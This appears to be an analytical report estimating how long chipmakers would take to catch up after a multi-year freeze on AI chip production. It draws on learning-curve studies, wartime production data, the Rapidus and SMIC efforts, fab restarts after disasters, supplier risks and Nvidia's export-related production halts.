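Let yearly research (or output) grow by a factor G each year, and set the total accumulated by the start of the freeze to 1. Without a freeze, the total would reach G^(F+T) by the time T years after the freeze ends. A complete stop lasting F years removes G^F − 1 of that. If research (or output) then jumps straight back to the yearly level it would have had anyway, the technology is still behind by

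delay = F + T − ln(G^(F+T) − G^F + 1) / ln G

The delay is F when the freeze ends (T = 0), then shrinks because the missed years become a smaller part of the total. The table gives the remaining delay in years after a three-year freeze. The growth rate for AI chips is roughly the recent one, the rate for all leading-edge wafers is an assumption, and the rate for research comes from the finding that the effort needed rises by about 7 percent a year.

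| What progress depends on | 2 years after the freeze | 5 years after | 10 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made (growing 60% a year) | 0.7 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| All leading-edge wafers (growing 20% a year) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Research (growing 7% a year) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

If node progress depends mainly on production volume, a strong recovery in output would make up most of the lost progress within a few years. If it depends mainly on research, nearly half of a three-year delay would remain a decade later, even if research budgets returned to trend at once. If budgets instead resumed at their pre-freeze level and growth rate, the delay would stay at three years.

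Chipmakers could spend more than the trend. To regain it within three years, they would have to fit six years of progress into three. If twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, this would take twice their old research effort at the start and about three times their old effort by the end. Doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the speed, since a node takes many steps that each depend on an earlier one. With the returns that Gan assumed for AI research, where doubling the speed takes four times the input, chipmakers would need four times their old effort from the start.

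### Why steady growth hides the cause

Past trends in cost and output can't easily show whether time or volume drives progress. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially, Q(t) = Q₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law, C = C₁ × Q^(−b), gives

C(t) = C₁ × Q₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

When output grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law with exponent b predicts the same fall in cost as Moore's law with rate m = bg. With a learning rate of 20 percent (b = 0.32) and output growing 60 percent a year (g = 0.47), cost falls by 14 percent a year, and an observer cannot tell whether time or output is responsible. The predictions diverge as soon as production halts. After a three-year halt, cost would be unchanged under Wright's law but 36 percent lower under Moore's law.

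Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how much this matters in practice, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminum and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in the data, they fitted several formulas to the earlier years, forecast the later ones, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

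Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind and fell only slightly further back at long horizons. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which the technology scholar Devendra Sahal had suggested as the reason the two laws look alike. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar test in which Wright's law again did only slightly better. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too.

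Wright's law forecast only slightly better than the alternatives, and this is weak evidence about a freeze because, as Nagy and colleagues note, yearly output rarely fell much for any technology in their data. In a freeze it would fall a great deal. They also tested a formula based on yearly output alone, which represents economies of scale. Its short-term forecasts were only slightly worse, so some of what looks like learning may be the advantage of running large plants. That advantage would return as soon as the plants were full again, even if engineers had forgotten some of what they knew.

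### What wartime production adds

Researchers can separate the effect of time from that of production volume only where output rose and fell sharply. Something other than cost must also have driven those changes, because falling prices normally bring in more buyers, making it unclear whether volume lowered costs or the other way round. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during World War II, which met both conditions. Battlefield needs largely set demand, and output of many products soared, leveled off and then dropped.

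Ford, for example, was making 400 M-20 armored cars a month in September 1943 but far fewer by the following spring. Even so, the labor needed for each car fell more or less continuously. That fits Wright's law, because cumulative output was still rising, but it also fits steady improvement over time.

To separate the effects of time and experience, Lafond and colleagues combined both laws in a single equation, C = C₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at), where Z is cumulative output, and fitted it to three datasets. Time accounted for 33 percent of the fall in cost in 152 monthly series on the labor needed for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60 percent in the unit costs of 523 military products, and 54 percent in price indices for War Department contracts. They conclude that time and experience contributed about equally.

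If chip technology behaved the same way, and output resumed its old growth after the freeze, a three-year production halt would leave the technology 1.2 to 2 years behind. The other 1 to 1.8 years of progress would come with time, despite the halt.

But during the war, unlike in years when factories stand idle, engineers kept working, new machinery arrived, and federal research grew quickly. Lafond and colleagues had no research data for individual products, so their time trend probably includes the effects of some of that research. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to a halt during which research continues, but much too optimistic for a full shutdown.

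The factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, which is closer to raising yields on an existing process than to inventing the next one. The versions of the model that included monthly output left out months in which a plant made nothing, though those months would be the most informative about a halt.

The results on labor held up well under other assumptions, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared once each series could have its own time trend. In an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, Mishina found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, and concluded that cumulative output had not caused the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in their much larger dataset.

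### Whether a known path is faster

Chipmakers could catch up quickly even if progress depends mainly on research, provided much of that research was already done. They have published roadmaps for the next few nodes, and a company developing a node that another company has already developed should need fewer experiments than the first one did. Several recent attempts to catch up test this idea.

Toyota, Sony and six other firms founded the Japanese company Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. Rapidus started without a fab, but it licensed technology from IBM and has received more than ¥2.35 trillion in public money (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). It began processing wafers with ASML's EUV machines in April 2025 and had a prototype by July, though its president did not say how many of the chips worked (Bloomberg, *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With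 Rapidus' First Chip Prototype*, 2025).

Progress then slowed. Rapidus reportedly missed a target in the summer of 2026 for working cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside every advanced processor. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, judged that combining transistors into memory cells was proving considerably harder than making the transistors. On December 3, Rapidus said that some of its most advanced chips would not enter mass production until the fiscal year ending in March 2029, or later. It blamed customers' rising technical demands, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Simpler chips are still due between October 2027 and March 2028.

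If Rapidus meets that date, it will have taken between five and six years to go from its founding to volume production. C.C. Wei estimates that TSMC takes five to seven years to develop and ramp a new node. A licensed process and a great deal of public money would therefore have roughly made up for Rapidus starting from nothing. A returning incumbent would not start from nothing. It would also have customers, whereas Rapidus had no firm commitment from any large customer in July 2026, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

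SMIC, the largest chipmaker in mainland China, began from a stronger position. It started making 14 nm chips in volume in late 2019. By 2022 it had produced a small 7 nm chip for mining bitcoin, and in 2023 it produced a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei. TSMC had taken about three years to get from 16 nm to 7 nm, and its first 7 nm process, like SMIC's, didn't use EUV, so SMIC was following a route it knew could work. SMIC still wasn't clearly faster than TSMC. Export controls restricted the machines it could buy, which probably offset some of the advantage of following a known route. TSMC wouldn't face such controls when it restarted after a freeze, but if its suppliers had closed, the effect could be similar.

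The most ambitious attempt to copy a known technology is China's effort to build its own EUV machine. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers reverse-engineered ASML's design and completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* adds that the team took some parts from older ASML machines. The prototype had not yet made a chip in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

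China's official goal is to make working chips on its prototype EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that ASML spent nearly two decades on EUV before customers put it to commercial use in 2019. Going from a prototype to working chips in five years would be fast by comparison, although machines reliable enough for a commercial fab would take longer.

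Hiring former ASML engineers has probably saved China years. But the team in Shenzhen has struggled to match the optics that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML, because Zeiss, not ASML, has that knowledge. If ASML and its suppliers all survived a freeze, they could resume work where they left off, but if a supplier like Zeiss closed, ASML would face the same problem as the Shenzhen team.

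China has got further with immersion DUV, an older form of lithography that ASML has dominated for two decades. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, and that SMIC and two other chipmakers are due to receive the first ones in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

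The forecast may still be right about scale. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move toward limited commercial use. The target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Companies that follow a known path can evidently build a first working product sooner than outsiders expect and still be far from volume production.

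Intel's 10 nm process was late even without a freeze. Intel led the industry at 14 nm and planned to ship 10 nm processors in 2016, but it sold only a small number in 2018 and didn't reach volume until 2019. Its staff, suppliers and customers were in place, and its 14 nm lines were busy the whole time. But it had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, using several new techniques at once and no EUV lithography.

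Intel's years of high output at 14 nm did not solve its problems at 10 nm, which counts against a simple reading of Wright's law. The 10 nm delay also shows that nodes can miss their roadmap dates without a freeze. If TSMC's A14 came out three years late after a three-year freeze, part of the delay might have happened anyway.

| Effort | Starting point | Outside help | Time taken | State in late 2026 |
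|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, 2 nm | New company without a fab | IBM license, ASML machines, public money | 5–6 years from founding to first volume, if on time | Working transistors, trouble with memory cells |
| SMIC, 7 nm | 14 nm in production | Foreign machines, but no EUV | Under 3 years to a small chip, about 4 to a phone processor | First Chinese DUV machines due |
| Chinese EUV | ASML's design to copy | Former ASML engineers, salvaged parts | 5 years from prototype to working chips, if achieved in 2030 | Prototype, no chips |
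| Intel, 10 nm | Industry leader at 14 nm | Its usual suppliers | About 3 years longer than planned | Solved; Intel now makes 18A chips |

Incumbents returning after a freeze should do better than Rapidus or SMIC, because they would have most of what those companies lacked. But no company in these efforts has moved through leading-edge nodes at twice the normal speed, which is roughly what a full catch-up within a few years would require.

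### Research without volume production

Governments could halt production but let companies continue their research. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2014), who found that technologies often improve a great deal before anyone sells them, so some progress clearly doesn't require production. But Lafond and colleagues also describe a study of a chemical company by Sinclair and others, which found that cost followed output most closely for products that had their own research projects. Sinclair and others argue that output affects how much a company can expect to gain from research. In a long halt, chipmakers might be free to keep improving their processes but have little reason to pay for the research.

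Research on test wafers can also make a process look more finished than it is. Samsung said it had made chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type Rapidus is trying to master, in high volume for a couple of years. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*, these were all a single bitcoin-mining design, made in low volume, with no SRAM and an area under 20 square millimeters. Chips that small can yield well even when the process still produces many defects. At 0.4 defects per cm², about 92 percent of 0.2 cm² dies have no defects, compared with only 4 percent of 8 cm² AI processors.

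Rare faults also take longer to find on a small line. Suppose a fault ruins one wafer in a thousand. A fab that starts 5,000 wafers a week would lose five a week to it, and engineers could soon trace it to a particular machine. A pilot line that starts 50 wafers a week would lose one about every 20 weeks. A process has many possible faults of this kind, and together they can ruin a large share of the output.

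The problem would be much smaller if the halt applied only to AI chips. Faisal reports that TSMC is making its 2 nm chips for Apple, so phone processors could still provide the volume needed to find rare faults. Larger chips would then benefit from a process that had already matured.

In a full shutdown with an exemption for research, engineers would have only test wafers, but they might still prevent most of the delay. TSMC has planned about a year for A14 to go from trial to volume production, the step that requires a working fab. If engineers finished developing A14 and its successors during a three-year freeze, chipmakers could skip the ramps of the earlier nodes and start with the latest. New nodes would then arrive perhaps one year late instead of three. However, A13 and A12 are extensions of A14, so a flaw in A14 that appears only in volume production could affect all three.

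### AI as a source of research labor

AI might also make up for engineers who leave during a freeze, or speed up the work of those who stay. In chip design, for example, Rapidus is offering customers tools that use AI agents, partly based on technology from the software company Cadence. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports a claim that these tools can complete designs up to twice as fast as conventional ones. One tool converts a customer's existing 7, 5 or 4 nm design into a trial version for Rapidus's 2 nm process and predicts its size, speed and power use. The customer can then decide whether a full design is worth the cost.

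Designing a leading-edge chip takes a year or longer, so halving that time would save at least six months. Tools that move a design from one process to another could be even more useful after a freeze, because designers could prepare versions of a chip for several nodes and use whichever fab reopened first. But if they had finished their designs during the freeze, faster design would do little to speed up the restart.

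Unlike design, process engineering requires waiting for wafers. Suppose each round of experiments takes three months in the fab, plus one month to analyze the results and plan the next round. A process two years from completion would then need six more rounds. If AI did the analysis and planning almost instantly, the work would still take 18 months. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds, the work would take nine months. Faster analysis would therefore save six months, and running fewer rounds would save another nine.

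AI could make a bigger difference to the amount of research labor. If it doubled each engineer's output, it would offset the loss of half the workforce, or about ten years of the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured. It would help most with tasks such as comparing defect patterns, searching old records and writing software, and less with opening a machine to replace a part. How much it helped would depend heavily on what engineers had written down before they left.

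The AI available to help chipmakers would probably improve during a production halt, because work on AI could continue on existing chips. Chipmakers might restart in 2030 with far more capable AI than they had in 2026. A wider pause that also covered AI development would remove much of that advantage. Even very capable AI would need measurements from real wafers to check its simulations, and during a full shutdown only a pilot line could provide them.

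## How long idle plants and suppliers would take to restart

The restart lag (L in the catch-up formula) would last until the processor, memory and packaging lines were all running again. Its length would depend on which plants the freeze stopped, how well their owners maintained them and whether their suppliers stayed in business.

### What would go idle

AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but more than 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and HBM. The logic share has since risen sharply because AI processors have moved to the 3 nm node, which phones were already using. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. These figures come from an analyst firm's model and aren't directly comparable with the 12 percent, because they leave out the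 5 nm lines and include the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers.

AI's share of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers is probably around 30 percent in 2026. According to Epoch AI, fabs worldwide were making about 4.3 million of these wafers a year at the end of 2025, including about 1.6 million 3 nm wafers at TSMC. AI processors used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If AI takes that many 5 nm wafers in 2026, plus 58 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, its share comes to 31 percent.

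A freeze on AI chips alone would therefore leave logic fabs with most of their work, but it could leave the 3 nm lines more than half empty. Some phone and laptop chips that AI has crowded out would return to those lines, while others are moving to 2 nm. The 3 nm lines would probably run at reduced volume for years rather than stop.

CoWoS lines would still be almost idle, but memory makers could convert part of their HBM production to ordinary memory. HBM starts as ordinary DRAM wafers, with extra steps to make vertical connections through the chips, so the wafer lines could switch, but the chip-stacking lines would be idle.

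Switching all HBM wafers to ordinary memory would increase the supply of ordinary memory by 30 to 40 percent. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for only about 9 percent of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits, but it takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Buyers would welcome the extra supply in a shortage. Ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues, so memory makers would at first have little reason to object. The extra supply would then push prices down.

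Memory makers would also lose the most revenue. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Packaging was 15 percent and logic was 13 to 14 percent.

### Earthquakes, fires and power cuts

Chipmakers have often restarted fabs, but nearly always after stops of days or weeks. Wafers can wait safely only at some points in the process, so engineers hold them at those points before a planned stop, according to a newsletter from FabTime (2017), which makes fab management software. After the stop, they retest the tools and spread the bunched-up wafers back out along the line, which can take several days.

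A sudden loss of power is worse, because it ruins wafers that are in the middle of a step. Recovery can take weeks. According to FabTime, the hardest machines to bring back are lithography machines and furnaces, which hold many wafers at once. A freeze announced a few months ahead would avoid most of this damage, since fabs could finish the wafers they had started.

*Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (Singal, 2026) describes several recoveries. After Taiwan's 2024 earthquake, chipmakers reportedly had about 70 percent of the affected tools running again within 10 hours. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, was offline for nearly a month in 2021 after winter storms destabilized the power grid. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas needed more than three months to recover from a fire at its Naka factory that same year.

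The Renesas fire broke out on March 19, and production restarted on April 17 at just under 10 percent of pre-fire capacity. Renesas (2021) hoped to be back at 100 percent by the end of May. According to a later Renesas update, capacity had reached 88 percent by then, and the last replacement machine, a wafer polisher, had arrived only on May 27. Capacity returned to 100 percent on June 24. Renesas expected shipments to recover about a month later, because wafers take time to pass through the line.

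The same factory took longer to recover from the earthquake of March 2011. Renesas resumed mass production on its two lines on June 1 and June 6, about 12 weeks after the earthquake. Renesas (2011) expected supply to return to its old level by the end of September, after more than six months, which was a month sooner than it had planned in May. That date depended on extra chips from its other factories and outside foundries.

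More advanced fabs probably take longer to recover. Danish Faruqui, a consultant whom Singal quotes, estimates that after a seven-day strike, a 28 nm fab could need two weeks to return to full production and a 3 nm fab could need four to six weeks.

These figures are a poor guide to recovery from a freeze of several years. Much of the work after a short stop, such as clearing out damaged wafers and testing every tool, takes about as long whether the fab was down for a week or a month. It would therefore be misleading to apply the 3 nm fab's ratio of four to six weeks of recovery per week of stoppage to a three-year halt, which would give a recovery time of 12 to 18 years. A long stop also adds different problems, such as corrosion and expired chemicals, and these cases provide little evidence about them.

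The recoveries also had help that might be scarce after a worldwide freeze. Renesas was repairing one factory while the rest of the industry ran normally, and carmakers sent people to help in 2011. After a freeze, every idle fab would need the same service engineers and spare parts in the same few months.

### Low volume, warm idle or cold

A fab that kept making some wafers would be the easiest to bring back. Its owner could run a few tools of each type at a time and rotate the work among them, so that none sat unused for long. Engineers would still be measuring wafers and would notice when a machine drifted. To return to full volume, the owner would need to call back staff and test the idle tools. Extra wafers could probably start within weeks and finish about three months later. The emptier 3 nm lines would be in this position after a freeze on AI chips alone.

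In a warm idle, the fab processes no wafers but the owner leaves power, clean air, pure water and vacuum pumps running. Filtered air keeps dust off the machines, and a constant temperature keeps lithography optics aligned. Pumps or dry nitrogen keep moisture out of the chambers, where it would react with chemical residues and corrode the metal. Pure water has to keep circulating because bacteria grow in still pipes. Even with this upkeep, chemicals expire, seals age and sensors drift.

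SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, has standards for idle modes, including guidance on how to return a tool from standby to full performance. The standards are intended to save energy while a tool has no wafers to process. A tool that restarts well after an hour may not do so after three years.

Before a warm fab could resume production, engineers would have to requalify each tool by checking it for leaks, cleaning and calibrating it, and running test wafers until the results matched the old records. Even a brief fault creates some of this work. Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time* puts the extra maintenance after an unexpected vacuum failure at six to seven hours per tool. Edwards sells vacuum equipment and services, so it has a reason to stress how disruptive failures are.

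After several years idle, each tool would need much more work. If a fab had 1,000 tools and each needed 100 hours of skilled labor, 500 technicians could do the work in five weeks. In practice they would have to wait for parts, and a few complicated machines would take much longer than the average, so one to three months seems a reasonable guess. A mature process might then need another six to nine months to recover its yield, for a total restart lag of roughly 7 to 12 months.

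In a cold shutdown, the operator turns off the power and stops maintaining the clean room. Moisture gets into chambers and gas lines, dust settles on optics, and seals and electronics fail. Besides testing every machine, workers would have to clean and recertify the building and flush or replace its pipes.

Individual tools can survive long idle periods. Greig, an executive at the used-equipment dealer SurplusGLOBAL, says that the company often stores machines for a year or more. It may just power on those in good condition, and it sends others for refurbishment. But a dealer can choose which machines to buy and doesn't need them all to work together. If 5 percent of the tools in a fab with 1,000 tools were beyond repair, the owner would have to find 50 replacements, and missing even one type of machine can hold up a whole line.

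| Condition during a freeze of several years | Main damage | Rough time to regain old output |
|---|---|---|
| Running at low volume | Little, if tools take turns | 3–6 months |
| Idle, with power and clean air | Expired chemicals, aging seals, drifting settings | 7–12 months |
| Cold | Corrosion, contamination, failed electronics | 18 months to 3 years |

The last figure is the least certain. It assumes that some replacement machines take more than a year to arrive, and that engineers then need several months to install them and restore yields. All three figures also assume that most of the engineers come back.

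Keeping an idle fab powered and maintained would cost little compared with rebuilding it. Suppose a fab cost $20 billion, including $15 billion for tools, and draws 50 megawatts when idle. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $44 million a year. Five hundred technicians at $150,000 each would add $75 million, and parts and service at 1 percent of the tools' price would add $150 million. The total would be about $270 million a year, or 1.3 percent of what the fab cost.

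At that rate, TSMC could keep 20 such fabs warm for $5.4 billion a year. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to 张. Shutting a fab cold to save money would make sense only if the owner expected the freeze to last for decades or the fab never to reopen.

Some owners might reach that conclusion, or run short of cash. A guide to closing fabs in Semiconductor Digest recommends comparing the options with a computer model of the factory that covers staffing, salvageable equipment and cash flow over the next 3 to 12 months. In a freeze with no fixed end, a company that planned only that far ahead could easily decide to sell its tools to fabs that were still running.

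### Buildings without tools

Several chipmakers have finished fab buildings and then left them without tools for years. Intel started building Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, in 2011, but announced in January 2014 that it would leave the new building empty for the time being. In February 2017 it said it would spend $7 billion to complete the fab and expected the work to take three to four years. By October 2020 the fab was making 10 nm processors.

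Intel's Fab 42 took at least as long as the two to three years TSMC needs for a new fab, even though its building was ready. Intel may not have been in a hurry, since its 10 nm process was late and opening earlier would have helped little.

Other empty buildings came into use sooner. Micron stopped work on a memory plant in Lehi, Utah, in 1996 after memory prices collapsed. A joint venture with Intel took it over in 2006 and was making flash memory there in early 2007. Texas Instruments finished the shell of a fab in Richardson, Texas, in 2006 and left it empty until 2009. It then bought tools from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker that had closed its plant in Virginia, and it was producing chips about a year later.

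The Richardson fab is an encouraging precedent for a restart, because its owner took machines from a closed factory and got them working in a different building. However, the machines had been idle for months rather than years, and the fab makes analog chips, whose features can be far larger than those of AI processors. In all three cases, toolmakers and experienced engineers were working elsewhere in the industry and could help.

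### Which suppliers could survive

ASML could probably get through several years without selling an EUV machine. In 2024 it took in about €28.3 billion, including €8.3 billion from new EUV machines and €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines. Most of the rest came from older types of lithography machine, which fabs also use to make chips for cars and appliances. If the freeze covered only AI chips, ASML would still service the EUV machines that make phone chips, though orders for new ones would fall because chipmakers would have less need to expand.

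A full shutdown of the leading edge would be much harder on ASML's EUV business and its specialist suppliers. The most important supplier is Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Zeiss also sells microscopes, medical equipment and eyeglass lenses, so the group would survive, but it might break up a team that had no mirrors to make. ASML has a strong reason to prevent this and owns just under a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary.

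Customers have paid to support ASML before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 percent of the company and pledged about €1.4 billion for its research, partly to speed up EUV. They could make a similar arrangement to keep a small EUV production line open during a freeze, but they would be paying for machines they couldn't yet use while their own revenue was down.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, comes mainly from a few Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. They also supply older fabs, so they would still have customers in a full shutdown, but no reason to make EUV resists. Chipmakers couldn't rely on stockpiles of these, because resist usually keeps for less than a year. A supplier restarting production would also have to match its old quality very closely. In 2019 one contaminated batch of photoresist chemicals cost TSMC about $550 million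 in quarterly revenue, according to Singal.

Gases are a smaller worry because helium, hydrogen and neon have many other uses, and older fabs would go on buying them. Ukraine supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 shut its two main producers. Prices soared, but chipmakers got by with stocks, recycling and other suppliers. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that it buys helium and hydrogen from several regions and keeps a safety stock, and that it expected no near-term disruption from the conflict in the Middle East.

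Companies that make equipment for HBM and advanced packaging would be in the most danger if a freeze covered only AI chips. Hanmi Semiconductor in South Korea, for example, relies heavily on sales of machines that bond the layers of an HBM stack.

| Supplier | Freeze on AI chips only | Full shutdown of the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of HBM and packaging tools | Lose most of their orders | Lose most of their orders |
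| ASML | Fewer EUV orders, steady service work | Survives on older machines; EUV teams at risk |
| Zeiss chip optics | Fewer mirrors to make | Survives; EUV mirror team at risk |
| Photoresist makers | Largely unaffected | Survive, but stop making EUV resists |
| Gas suppliers | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

A shortage of spare parts could delay restarts in all these groups. A toolmaker that survives may still stop making parts for a machine model that nobody is running, and its suppliers may have scrapped the equipment they used to make those parts. Idle fabs could take parts from one another's machines for a while, but each machine they stripped would reduce the capacity they could later restart.

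### Nvidia's chips for China

Production of one group of AI chips has already stopped and restarted, when American export rules changed. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. According to a report relayed by TrendForce (2025), Nvidia canceled its orders and gave up its reserved production slots at TSMC, which assigned the lines to other work.

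By July the government had promised to license H20 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to a Reuters report summarized by OODA Loop. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and ordered 300,000 more from TSMC later that month. His estimate was never properly tested, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in August Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it again.

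Huang's figure of nine months is long for a product that factories had been making only three months earlier. A new chip takes five to six months to make, with about three months in the fab and then, Epoch AI assumes, about 10 weeks between the processor wafer leaving the fab and the finished chip shipping. The remaining three or four months were presumably for finding free production slots and ordering memory. Huang also had a reason to give a high figure, since he wanted customers to order early.

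The H200, a much more powerful chip, followed a similar course. When President Trump approved its export to China in December 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters figure that Epoch AI cites. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) noted that any new chips for China would compete with other customers' orders for scarce supply. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported that Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia had licenses for many Chinese customers and was restarting production. Chiam and colleagues write that Nvidia turned to Amkor, an outside packaging company, rather than rely on TSMC's CoWoS lines.

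If the new H200s took the usual five to six months to make, the first would have been ready eight or nine months after Trump's approval. Some of that time went to obtaining licenses.

In both cases Nvidia stopped making one product while the plants and their staff stayed busy with others. Five to six months is therefore close to the minimum time between starting new wafers and shipping AI chips after any production halt, however well the industry had maintained its factories. Chipmakers could shorten this time if they were allowed to store finished processor wafers and memory during the halt, leaving only packaging to do afterward.

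### The memory slump and the shortage

Memory makers made something like a partial output cut in 2023. Demand for phones and PCs had dropped after the pandemic, and memory prices collapsed. SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half. Micron started nearly 30 percent fewer wafers and reduced its workforce by about 15 percent. Samsung's chip division lost more than $11 billion over the year.

Production recovered quickly once demand came back, and SK Hynix was profitable again by the last quarter of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales rose from about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A slump of more than a year, with heavy losses and layoffs, evidently did not stop memory makers from expanding sales of their most difficult product more than fourfold in under two years. But their lines had only slowed, and HBM was the one product they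 had a strong reason to keep investing in.

Building new capacity took much longer. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that memory was so scarce by 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 90 percent in one quarter. Matsuoka, a computer scientist who takes these figures from other reports, writes that significant new fab capacity will arrive only in 2027 and 2028, and that SK Hynix's leaders have warned of a shortage lasting until 2030. Chiam and colleagues say the constraint is clean-room space, since companies must finish the buildings before installing more machines.

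The shortage is mainly due to the growth of AI, which memory makers had not planned for. The slump probably made it worse, because in 2023 companies decided not to start fabs that could have opened in 2025 or 2026. A production halt on AI chips would have a similar effect on a larger scale. Memory makers might return to their old HBM output within a year after the halt ended, but then need several more years to build the clean rooms they would have built during it.

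### Growing beyond the old capacity

TSMC usually takes two to three years to build a fab, but it can build one faster on a site it already uses. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later. Its second Arizona fab, where the building is already complete, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

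Waiting for machines can also delay a fab. Chipmakers typically wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine and then need several months to install it. ASML sold only about 40 to 55 EUV machines a year between 2021 and 2025, with no strong upward trend, despite the AI boom in the second half of that period. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. By October it was describing equipment supply as tight, according to 张.

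Even in a boom, the physical inputs to AI chips have grown more slowly than the chips' total computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew by about 30 percent and the HBM market grew by about 50 percent in value. CoWoS capacity rose by almost 90 percent over the year and should rise by about another 40 percent in 2026. AI computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year because chips improved and a larger share of the wafers went to AI.

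To grow faster than this after a freeze, companies would need a reserve, such as better chip designs finished during the freeze, clean rooms built in advance, or wafers taken from other products.

Taking wafers from phones would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that, with enough memory and packaging, a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. Those chips would be equivalent to 3.4 million H100s, or about a quarter of the AI computing power sold in 2025. TSMC could make this switch within months, but only once, and phone makers would lose those wafers.

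Clean rooms built during the freeze could make a larger difference, even if they contained no tools. A company that built them and also ordered EUV machines a year or more before the freeze ended could start production in the new fab soon after its old ones restarted. A company that waited until the freeze ended to order anything would need three to five years to get a new fab to full output.

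## What happened in other industries that stopped and restarted

No leading-edge chipmaker has shut down for years and then started again, but companies in other industries have. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* is the widest search for examples of catching up afterward, and its answer is no. It looked for a clear trend, a pause imposed from outside, and then growth fast enough to return to the old trend. The search covered several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on cost and output, and the other with 21 case studies, mostly of record performance.

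### A search for catch-up growth

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when World War II turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Speeds then rose sharply for two years but did not quite reach the prewar trend before another pause. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first took the record in 1963. Record attempts also had small budgets. With more money, someone might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

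Progress in optical cables paused because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cable would work. It then returned quickly to trend, which looked even more like a catch-up. Because the technology itself caused the pause, this case is weak evidence about what happens when a government stops an industry that could have continued.

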